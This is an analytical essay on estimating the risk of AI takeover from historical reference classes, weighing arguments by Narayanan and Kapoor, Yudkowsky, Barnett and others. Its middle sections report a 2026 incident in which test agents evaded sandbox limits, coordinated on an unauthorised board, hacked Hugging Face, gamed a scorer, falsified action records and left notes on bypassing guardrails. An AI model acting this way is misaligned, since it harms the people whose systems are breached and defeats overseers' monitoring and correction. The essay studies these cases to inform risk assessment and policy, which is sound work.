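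People usually survive a takeover of their resources and can record it. Farrell and colleagues could use the archives of Indigenous nations to measure lost land because people from those nations had survived to keep them. If some earlier invention had taken most people's farms and savings, their descendants would know and historians would have recorded it. Survivorship bias would apply only to the extent that a takeover also killed people. The absence of such takeovers from the history of technology is therefore much better evidence than the absence of extinction, as long as some earlier technologies could have taken resources.

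### Inventions that could own something

A radio uses some space and electricity, but it can't open a bank account or stop its owner from switching it off. The same is true of nearly all the technologies in the panic record. People feared that these technologies would harm children's minds or the air, and nobody thought they would come to own property.

Some earlier fears were about resources. In 1812, English handloom weavers and their neighbours attacked mills that used power looms, because they expected the machines to ruin their trade. Over the next decades the weavers' wages fell by more than half. They were right about their own losses, even though later generations grew much richer. But the gains went to the mill owners, not to the machines. People who see AI as a normal technology expect it to follow this pattern, with humans keeping whatever the machines produce.

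The closest earlier alarm appeared in *Wired* in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines might copy themselves beyond human control. The Genetic Literacy Project's article treats this as a typical panic and notes that a calmer piece followed eight years later. But Joy thought people might be able to build these machines by about 2030, and nobody had built them by 2008, so his warning had not yet failed. It was also partly about advanced AI, so it can't serve as an independent case for judging other warnings about advanced AI.

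Corporations may be the best example, if a legal invention counts as a technology. A corporation can own land, sign contracts and outlive its founders. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1816 that he hoped to crush America's "monied corporations" at birth, because they already dared to challenge the government. According to figures Freitas-Groff collects, corporations now hold about 54% of the world's assets, and governments another 9%. This could support Jefferson's fear, but one could argue that people own and run corporations and mostly deal with them by choice. Freitas-Groff notes that people might not hand over their resources to AI so willingly.

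Corporations are perhaps the only earlier feared invention that could hold resources itself, and people disagree about how they turned out. The Beta calculation gives a mean risk of 25% for the next such invention if corporations count as harmless, and 75% if they count as a takeover.

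## The view that no reference class fits advanced AI

Some writers give up on reference classes for advanced AI altogether rather than choose between such different estimates. They include people who think fear of AI is exaggerated and people who think it is far too weak.

### Coins, cars and asteroids

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a base rate is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced the past cases and the one that will produce the new case. Every coin toss works the same way, so past tosses are an excellent guide. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% depending on which records it uses, but that is still good enough for setting a price. Political events are harder to assign to a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor quote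 Tetlock's remark that a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction caused by AI much further along this scale. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. For example, people design AI systems, test whether they obey and decide how many to make, while mammoths had no such control over the hunters who killed them.

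This objection is weaker against a narrower question. A forecaster who asks what advanced AI would do after it arrives can ignore the chance that nobody builds it. She can also estimate the chance that humans lose control separately, and use history only to estimate how likely a stronger party is to take a weaker one's resources when nobody can stop it. But she still needs a basis for her estimate of losing control, and the result depends heavily on it. If history suggests 80% for the taking of resources, the total probability is 8% when the chance of losing control is 10%, and 0.08% when it is 0.1%.

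A good theory can sometimes replace a reference class. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as size increases, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a similar rule connecting today's AI failures to a takeover, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one from the experienced forecasters.

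Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such estimates, though not to people making them for research or for their own decisions. A government that stops a company from releasing a model has to explain why, and they hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They accept that people can draw qualitative lessons from past breakthroughs and disasters, but they don't accept that a percentage drawn from those events can justify a costly law.

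### Whether overestimates would show

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether a forecaster's record is a good reason to trust a forecast when nobody can check the method behind it. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it exactly. The other does the same unless the probability is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so this changes only about one in a hundred of her forecasts.

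Scoring rules reward forecasters for putting high probability on what then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster whose probabilities are exact with one who never goes below 1%. They calculate that each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the exact one to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared errors. If ε is the 1% floor, the average gap between their scores is roughly ε² under the logarithmic rule and ε³ under the Brier score, while luck moves each score far more. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, which gives 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

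That is too strong, because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, as competitors in a tournament usually do, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. A simpler test is to collect someone's forecasts of 1% and count how many came true. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a forecaster who made 300 such forecasts and saw none come true should suspect that her estimates are too high.

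But her 300 forecasts would probably be about bank failures or coups, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument against relying on those. If someone excellent at predicting elections announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe them, because skill at one task may not carry over to the other. The same doubt applies to a forecaster with a superb record on coups who estimates that the risk from advanced AI is low.

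### Balls from one barrel

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to expect disaster from advanced AI, had criticized reference classes years earlier. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) uses an experiment with Japanese students as its example of the outside view working well. The students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. Yudkowsky agrees that such a student should go by her record, because her next essay is like another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

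Yudkowsky doesn't think self-improving AI is similar enough to any set of past cases to be forecast from them. A contributor to the website LessWrong had classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. The economist Robin Hanson had classed it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which sped up growth, and had worked out that the next economy might double in size every week or two. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the point at which human design began to do what evolution had done, and conclude that anyone expecting continuity would look foolish. He dislikes this "reference class tennis" because, whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their class all along.

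Yudkowsky objects mainly to people who name a reference class to end an argument. They say that the base rate settles the question and that thinking further about how AI works will only make the estimate worse. The homework experiments support that advice for homework, but nobody has run similar experiments on new kinds of mind. He prefers to reason about causes, even if he can then make only weak and vague predictions.

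Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to stop the conversation. He thinks the inside and outside views differ only in degree. The outside view relies on features already known to be useful, while the inside view relies on more abstract ideas, such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and on longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to say what these ideas leave out and how well other people had used them to make predictions.

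This seems a fair request, because reasoning about causes also relies on past cases. Much of the reason for believing that intelligence brings control over resources is that humans gained so much control. Yudkowsky's vagueness also makes his prediction less useful. Predicting that some AI system will eventually improve itself very fast is less likely to be wrong than predicting the date a textbook will be finished, but a government can't use that prediction to judge whether the risk of takeover is 2% or 90%.

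### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) complains that people pick comparisons to suit their conclusions. One of his examples is AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's comparison of training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever. Chimpanzees show that careful upbringing can fail, but neither they nor golden retrievers show how likely it is to fail with AI.

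The choice between a chimpanzee and a retriever is not quite arbitrary. Chimpanzees have wild ancestors, while retrievers descend from dogs that people bred over many generations, partly for friendliness. The choice therefore depends on whether the speaker believes that training an AI system is like breeding, which Boudry and his critics argued about when they compared AI to cattle. If she states her belief and gives her reasons, people can check them, but Barnett is right that the chimpanzee story doesn't make this possible by itself.

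He makes an exception for comparisons that belong to a proper reference class, but says these are also weak until someone searches for all the relevant cases without favouring those that evoke a preferred image. His objection therefore applies strongly to a list of famous conquistadors and much less to a table of 111 countries.

Barnett mostly prefers direct arguments about AI. Only for comparison, he offers his own picture of AI systems that people shape, inspect and select to fill human roles, with gradual progress and growing regulation. He calls this a fairly straightforward extrapolation of trends in 2024. But extrapolating from recent AI systems assumes that later ones will resemble them, so he is also using a reference class. Recent AI systems may well be a better reference class than chimpanzees, but none of them is more capable than people.

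### What a disputed number is good for

Freitas-Groff replies to Yudkowsky that a reference class should be the starting point for discussion. He suggests updating from it according to how strongly each further argument favours one outcome over the other. Suppose a forecaster starts at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49, and then finds evidence that is four times as likely if AI will take over as if it won't. Her odds become 4 to 49, or about 7.5%. Someone who started at 50% would move to 80% on the same evidence. The starting class still matters a great deal, but both forecasters can now say how much evidence would change their minds.

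His reply about tennis, that rival classes expose what each side must believe, can be tested on two sharply opposed classes in Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests that the risk of AI wiping us out is about 0%. But about a dozen times, Alexander writes, an early human species or its relatives gave rise to a more intelligent successor that wiped it out, which suggests about 100%. He doesn't endorse either number, but argues that choosing between them takes as much argument as any other way of thinking about AI.

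The 100% figure depends on some doubtful beliefs. A species that gradually evolves into another has not lost anything to it, and *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus*, one of Alexander's pairs, seem to have lived in the same part of East Africa for several hundred thousand years. The 0% figure requires believing that advanced AI is like the printing press in the ways that matter. Few people would fully defend the beliefs behind either figure, so the comparison has narrowed the range a little, as Freitas-Groff hoped, but it has not produced the kind of justification that Narayanan and Kapoor want from a government.

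Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities are useful even for events with no clear reference class, because people interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" in very different ways. Her example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022, some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade, while the estimate on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, since there have been many wars to serve as a reference class and this question had an answer within months.

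Hickman's better example is about two people who disagree over AI. One puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at one in a million and the other at 10%. Both imagine an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. The optimist gives this a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if it happened. The pessimist gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%. They therefore disagree about something much nearer than extinction, and events may settle that disagreement.

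The optimist's numbers contradict each other, however. A 1% chance of an attack that would leave the risk at one in a thousand contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the total she gave. Hickman does not mention this, but it strengthens Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught the contradiction if the optimist had only called the risk "negligible". Consistent numbers can still be far from the truth, though.

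### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They list reasons why estimates of AI risk may be too high, such as that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting it. They leave out reasons why estimates may be too low, explaining in a footnote that high estimates need closer examination because campaigners use them to justify limits on freedom.

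Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, propose a sliding scale in which a measure needs more justification if it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, if those people are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. One of their cautionary examples is the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. The government later backed down, and encryption now protects online banking.

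According to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in September 2026. A ban would restrict companies before any takeover, but it would go through the normal lawmaking process in Congress. Whether it would restrict the wrong people depends on the danger it is meant to prevent. When a terrorist misuses a chatbot, someone other than the company has used its tool for harm, but if an AI system takes resources for itself, the company that built and ran it is the most obvious party to hold responsible. Kapoor and Narayanan's scale was designed mainly for misuse, and it requires less of people who want to prevent takeover.

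One can also use their liberal principle to put the burden of proof on developers. If the state should not limit a company's freedom for reasons it can reasonably reject, perhaps the company should not risk other people's savings and farmland for reasons they can reasonably reject. Governments already make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Regulators can judge a medicine by clinical trials, but nobody has an equivalent for advanced AI. If neither side can prove its case, the policy depends on who bears the burden of proof. Requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban for now, while requiring proof of danger might amount to permission until a takeover was under way.

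A government could instead ask how high the risk would have to be to justify each measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover would cost 10,000 units and that any one of three measures would halve its probability. An incident-reporting scheme that costs one unit is worth having if the risk is above 0.02%, a testing regime that costs 50 if it is above 1%, and a long ban that costs 1,000 if it is above 20%. A government that can only place the risk between 0.1% and 10% can therefore accept the reporting scheme and reject the ban, but it can't yet decide about testing.

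Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risk, including whether a policy would raise or lower it. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands may make it easier to monitor, but it also concentrates power and lets one failure do more damage. So a measure that I assumed would halve the risk could raise it. They recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong, such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protection.

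They do not fully follow this advice. They also want governments to promote competition and the open release of models, cautiously and with a readiness to change course, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it. By their own standard of robustness, open release, like a ban, needs a defence for the case in which its supporters are wrong about AI.

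### Doubt about safety

Narayanan and Kapoor open their 2024 essay with an example about aliens. If they announced an 80% chance of a landing within ten years, they say, nobody would take it seriously without evidence. Alexander's essay, which criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for moving from "nobody can foresee this" to "we should go ahead", also uses aliens as an example. It imagines that astronomers have spotted a starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. There is no base rate for such visits, but nobody would conclude that this one must be harmless.

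In the first example we don't know whether any aliens are coming, while in the second we don't know what they will do. A forecast that assumes advanced AI will arrive is closer to the second, except that people build AI systems and can study them along the way. Alexander's reply is an argument against treating the lack of a reference class as a reason for calm. It doesn't show that the risk is high, and his own 33% estimate for extinction needs a defence as much as a very low estimate does.

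Whether uncertainty should worry us depends on what usually happens when people get things wrong. Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, contrasts an airliner with a new computer program. After decades of engineering, an airliner crashes only if several things fail together. A new program usually fails the first time it runs, and fixing one bug still leaves others that can crash it. If advanced AI is like the new program, the fact that safety researchers may have misunderstood it is no reason to worry less.

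A commenter called titotal replied that for a takeover to happen, people have to build the system, and it then has to rebel, win, and kill or enslave everyone. To be 90% confident that all four steps will happen, one must be about 97% confident of each, given the steps before it. The same arithmetic also limits confidence in safety. If 20 developers each build such a system and the risks are independent, a 90% chance that no system takes over requires each to be about 99.5% safe.

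Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid claiming that AI is safe, but they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Hickman asks by how much. They can defend the claim that risk would increase without giving a number, just as someone can know that removing a smoke alarm makes a house more dangerous without knowing how likely a fire is. "Unnecessary" is harder to defend, because it depends on how large the risk is. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their later work, argues that they are too quick to infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves using past technologies as a reference class, though they don't take a percentage from it.

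*AI as Normal Technology* describes catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help to find out. In catastrophic misalignment, an AI system does enormous harm by pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The paper compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. They kept measuring its path until they could rule out an impact, years before that date. Researchers can also study AI systems before deployment, but some evidence about what advanced AI does with power may become available only after it has gained power.

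## Whether advanced AI is an agent or a tool

A power loom could ruin a weaver, but only because its owner decided where to put it and kept the money it made. If people direct advanced AI in the same way, past technologies are the closest reference class, and any resources taken will be taken by people. If advanced AI instead pursues its own aims, colonists and early humans are closer reference classes.

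An aim in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness. A chess program aims at checkmate because its moves tend towards that result whatever its opponent does. An AI system has an aim of its own if nobody gave it that aim and it keeps pursuing it when people would prefer otherwise. Researchers can check for this by asking whether the system pursues goals over long periods, whether it acquires access or resources that nobody granted, whether it carries on when told to stop, and whether its makers can correct it. A loom does none of the first three things and its makers can correct it, whereas Cortés, who sailed against orders and enlisted the men who came to arrest him, did all three and his superiors couldn't correct him.

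### Control from outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't rule out large effects.

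Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI systems having good aims. Researchers distinguish alignment, giving a system the aims its makers intend, from control, limiting what it can do whatever its aims are. Banks already rely on control when they stop cashiers from opening the vault alone and have someone else check the till, so a manager need not know whether a cashier is honest. Similarly, a company can give an AI system only the access its job requires, monitor what it does and install cut-offs that work without its cooperation. *A guide to understanding AI as Normal Technology*, their companion essay from September 2025, says that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it could not remove them by improving its own design.

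They also expect a smaller capability gap between AI and humans than people who fear takeover. They argue that humans owe their abilities mainly to their tools, which now include AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and trained people with AI to help them. But people can only depend on that help if AI is already a tool, so this argument can't prove that AI is one.

The other half of their case is that AI spreads slowly. Developers have to turn a new capability into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a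 diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% in a year. If institutions hand over decisions this slowly, they will have years to notice mistakes and take the decisions back.

Slow adoption protects resources that people might hand to AI, but it does much less to protect resources that an AI system might take. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that criminal attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The same would be true of an AI system that behaved like an attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan want society to prepare many separate defences rather than rely on keeping dangerous models out of circulation, which depends on a single chokepoint.

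### Aims that nobody chose

Developers shape an AI system's aims indirectly, by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This strengthens whatever produced the high scores, which may not be what the developers intended. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues published an experiment in which they trained an AI system to reach a coin that always lay at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the system often ran straight past it to the end. The researchers could not have detected this problem from the training scores, because reaching the coin and reaching the end had always earned the same reward.

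People who expect a takeover think the same thing could happen on a larger scale. A system that trains on thousands of difficult tasks might learn to seek access, get around obstacles and never give up, because these habits help with nearly all of them. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that control is enough without alignment and that advanced AI will spread slowly. The bank's safeguards work because the auditor understands banking at least as well as the cashier. An auditor who couldn't follow the cashier's work would offer much less protection.

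The coin experiment shows that training can produce an aim nobody chose. That aim was to run to the end of a level, which doesn't require taking anyone's resources, so the experiment doesn't show that unchosen aims will be ambitious. The argument also needs evidence that such aims lead AI systems to go beyond their tasks and take other people's property.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which are copies of a model that each use software tools to work through a task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tried to cut the models off from the internet, and the agents were supposed to work separately. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from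 a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to generate the passing answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they got those answers. The attack could not have improved their scores, because the scorer made no such check.

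One reading of the incident is that OpenAI built a faulty product and tested it in a poorly secured environment. It ran the models with reduced safeguards on 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thought a freely available model from 2025 could do the same in most networks with suitable software. Ptacek thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's defences were better. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

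People who see AI as an agent point to what the agents wrote as they worked. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then added "Yet goal solution". Another held back until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access for the group, much as Omohundro's theory predicts. OpenAI published these notes a month after Fortune reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking. They show that at least some agents recognised what they were doing. Other agents also recognised that this was hacking and refused to take part.

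The two readings are compatible. An AI can be a faulty tool and also an agent that looks for other ways to reach its goal, which a faulty lift does not do. The genie in Schneier (2026), *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, fits both readings, since a genie in a story grants the wish it hears by means the wisher would never have allowed. Without an international agreement on regulation, Schneier wants defenders to have the best AI available and opposes banning models that are good at hacking. This resembles Kapoor and Narayanan's plan, and it also relies on the defenders' AI doing what they ask.

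Other companies have had similar failures. Live in the Future's *AI Weekly* (2026) lists Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had breached three companies' systems since April, and a case at Meta in which a misconfigured test gave a model internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute, which Schneier quotes on his blog, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

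These were all tests of hacking, so they probably overstate how often agents break into systems during office work. Developers also train their models in similar ways, so the results from different companies are not fully independent evidence. Still, the problem is unlikely to be the fault of one careless firm.

### How current agents answer the four questions

Current agents can pursue a goal for days. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google for poorly documenting its claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916, but they accepted that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. People set those tasks, and the July agents' aim of passing came from the test itself. But AI Weekly mentions an OpenAI agent that left notes for future versions of itself on how to bypass the company's guardrails. Such notes could let an aim outlast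 a single task.

The July agents also clearly acquired access that nobody had granted, but it is less clear whether they would have carried on if told to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes OpenAI shutting down the agents' messages in early July, after which the persistent agents set up a new board. OpenAI says it wiped the old board as a side effect of repairing the software after an outage, and that the people in charge of the repair didn't understand what the board was. It then launched new agents, which built another one. The behaviour therefore returned in new copies, but nobody had told those copies to stop.

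Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, describes "sacrificial" agents that deliberately ended their own runs by submitting their work early, so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. These agents evidently had no overriding drive to keep running. But soldiers also give up their lives for armies that don't intend to surrender, so the sacrifices are little evidence of whether the group would have accepted a shutdown.

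OpenAI's evidence on correction is fairly encouraging. In a test it built after the breach, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI produced both findings itself, with hindsight. Even a hundredfold improvement could leave many failures across millions of uses.

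The companies did not always catch these failures promptly. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI then locked away the research model and paused some of its training. People could therefore still stop the system, but by then agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

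The agents also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all of them small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Greenblatt says the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, since they were mostly trying to fool the scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but much less so about whether humans can control them, because the people monitoring an agent may rely on the same records as the scorer.

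The tool view and the agent view each fit part of the evidence. An AI system broke into another company, which no loom or radio ever did, but engineers could still switch it off, unlike a human conqueror. A forecaster who relies only on past technologies or only on conquests has to explain the fact that doesn't fit.

### Breeding and training a stronger party

People design AI systems, train them and choose which ones to keep. The Aztecs had no such role in shaping Cortés, nor did Guam's birds in shaping the brown tree snake. Domesticated animals seem the obvious reference class for something people shape this way, which is why Boudry compared AI systems to cattle.

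Jared Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), counts 14 species of large domesticated mammals. None has taken control of people's land or wealth. Freitas-Groff's method for clean records would give 0.5/15, or about 3.3%, as the chance that the next such species will. But none of the 14 was more capable than people at anything that brings power, so their record is almost no evidence about what a more capable agent would do. In all 14 cases, people were the more capable party, and they bred the animals. If advanced AI is the more capable party, people are in the position of the cattle. The last aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in 1627. There are now more than a billion cattle, but none of them decides where it lives or when it dies.

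Domestication is more useful as evidence about how well selection works. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting only those that were calmest around people. Within a few decades most of the pups sought out human company, as dogs do. Many also had floppy ears or spotted coats, which nobody had selected for, though critics point out that some of these traits already existed on the fur farms that supplied his first foxes. If training AI works like this, people could make it reliably friendly quite quickly, but with some side effects they didn't choose.

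In Belyaev's test, someone reached towards a fox and recorded how it reacted. The fox didn't know that its reaction would decide whether it bred. The July agents, by contrast, read about their scorer and tried to make cheating look legitimate. Selecting among systems that can do this may favour those that are good at appearing to behave well, as well as those that do behave well. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that training had then reinforced it. A fox breeder would have made the same mistake by rewarding foxes that had learned to look tame during the test.

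Some rulers have trained people who became stronger than them. The sultans of Egypt bought boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea, raised them as soldiers and promoted the ones they trusted. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, murdered the new sultan, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. The sultans had chosen, trained and armed the people who overthrew their dynasty, so this case is closer to the fear about AI than cattle farming is. But it is a single famous coup, and a fair base rate would also have to count the many rulers who kept slave soldiers for generations without losing their thrones.

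The Mamluks also arrived with ordinary human ambitions, whereas an AI system gets its aims from how people build and train it. Developers therefore have more influence than the sultans did. They can test the same system in a thousand staged emergencies, read much of the reasoning it writes down, and delete it if they don't like the result. But the sultans could at least use their own desires to guess what a soldier might want.

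### What would move each side

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. The July intrusion counts against this claim, because the model did its damage during a developer's testing programme. They could reply that giving an agent tools on a connected network is a form of deployment. But then deployment begins in the laboratory, and the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and governments offers no protection against it.

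The table lists observations that should shift a reasonable person on either side.

| Question | Would support the agent view | Would support the tool view |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pursue goals over long periods? | Agents carry an aim that nobody gave them from one job to unrelated ones | Their aims end with the job, even when it lasts for months |
| Does it acquire what nobody granted? | Agents collect money or computing power that their tasks don't need | Agents with ordinary safeguards stay within their permissions |
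| Does it persist when told to stop? | Agents evade a direct order | Agents stop at once, even when they are close to finishing |
| Can its makers correct it? | Misbehaviour returns after retraining when agents think nobody is watching | Corrections keep working as models become more capable |

Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They plan to turn their testing project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early-warning system for when agents can transform particular fields. They think that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale rather than slightly, because their view and the opposing one rest on different accounts of how technology affects society. But people can answer the questions in the table separately. For example, an AI system might well seek access nobody granted and still stop when ordered.

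Evidence of good behaviour will take longer to collect than evidence of bad behaviour. If a new model went through the AI Security Institute's challenge 122 times without incident, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 2.4%, with 95% confidence. Even that assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log every such incident and investigate the worst, asking what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment produced them. The tool view will become much more convincing if investigators can trace each failure to a specific mistake, and fixing the mistake prevents similar failures in the next model. But if the same aims keep returning after different fixes, developers will have less reason to think they are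 choosing the model's aims.

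## When a stronger party takes and when it trades

France could quickly occupy Luxembourg, but French people pay for what they get from it. So a large capability gap doesn't always lead to takeover, even when both parties have aims of their own. An AI system that wanted more electricity might likewise buy it, depending on what it would gain by paying and what it would lose by stealing.

### Ten for the land, two for the trade

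A stronger party that cares only about its own gain takes a resource when V − C > T, where V is the resource's value to it, C is its losses from taking the resource, and T is its gain from trading with the holders. Suppose some land is worth 10 to it and trade with the people living there is worth 2. It will take the land if its losses from doing so are less than 8. If they are 5, for example, it gains 5 by taking the land and only 2 by trading.

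This assumes that taking the land ends the trade. If the people had to keep trading afterwards to eat, the stronger party could have both the land and the trade, and would take the land at any cost below 10.

A capability gap makes resistance easier to overcome. It can also make land more valuable to the stronger party, since a party that can build a data centre on a pasture gets more from it than a shepherd does. And it can shrink the gain from trade, because the stronger party can make for itself more of what the weaker one sells. All three favour taking, which is the best reason to think that a big enough gap would end in takeover.

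But some of the reasons a stronger party doesn't take have little to do with how much stronger it is. If France seized Luxembourg, its allies would punish it, and most French people would think the seizure wrong. An AI system could be far more capable than people and still leave their property alone because other AI systems would retaliate, or because it had values like the ones that keep Thorstad from robbing banks.

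### What comparative advantage guarantees

People who expect AI to trade with us often appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's finding that two parties can both gain from exchange even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* illustrates it with two invented countries. Freedonia makes ten hot dogs in six hours and 15 buns in four. Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, which would take Freedonia 26 hours alone and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, the hours fall to 25 and 45. Both gain because Freedonia can make 22.5 buns in the time it needs for ten hot dogs, while Sylvania can make only 15 in the time it needs for ten.

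The theorem shows that Sylvania can do at least as well by trading as by working alone, but not that trading will bring in enough to live on. Suppose a program does a translator's work for 10 cents an hour, and firms can run as many copies as they like. Nobody will pay the translator more than 10 cents an hour. She may still gain by accepting that wage if she has no better use for her time, but a ten-hour day would earn her $1, and her food costs $5 a day.

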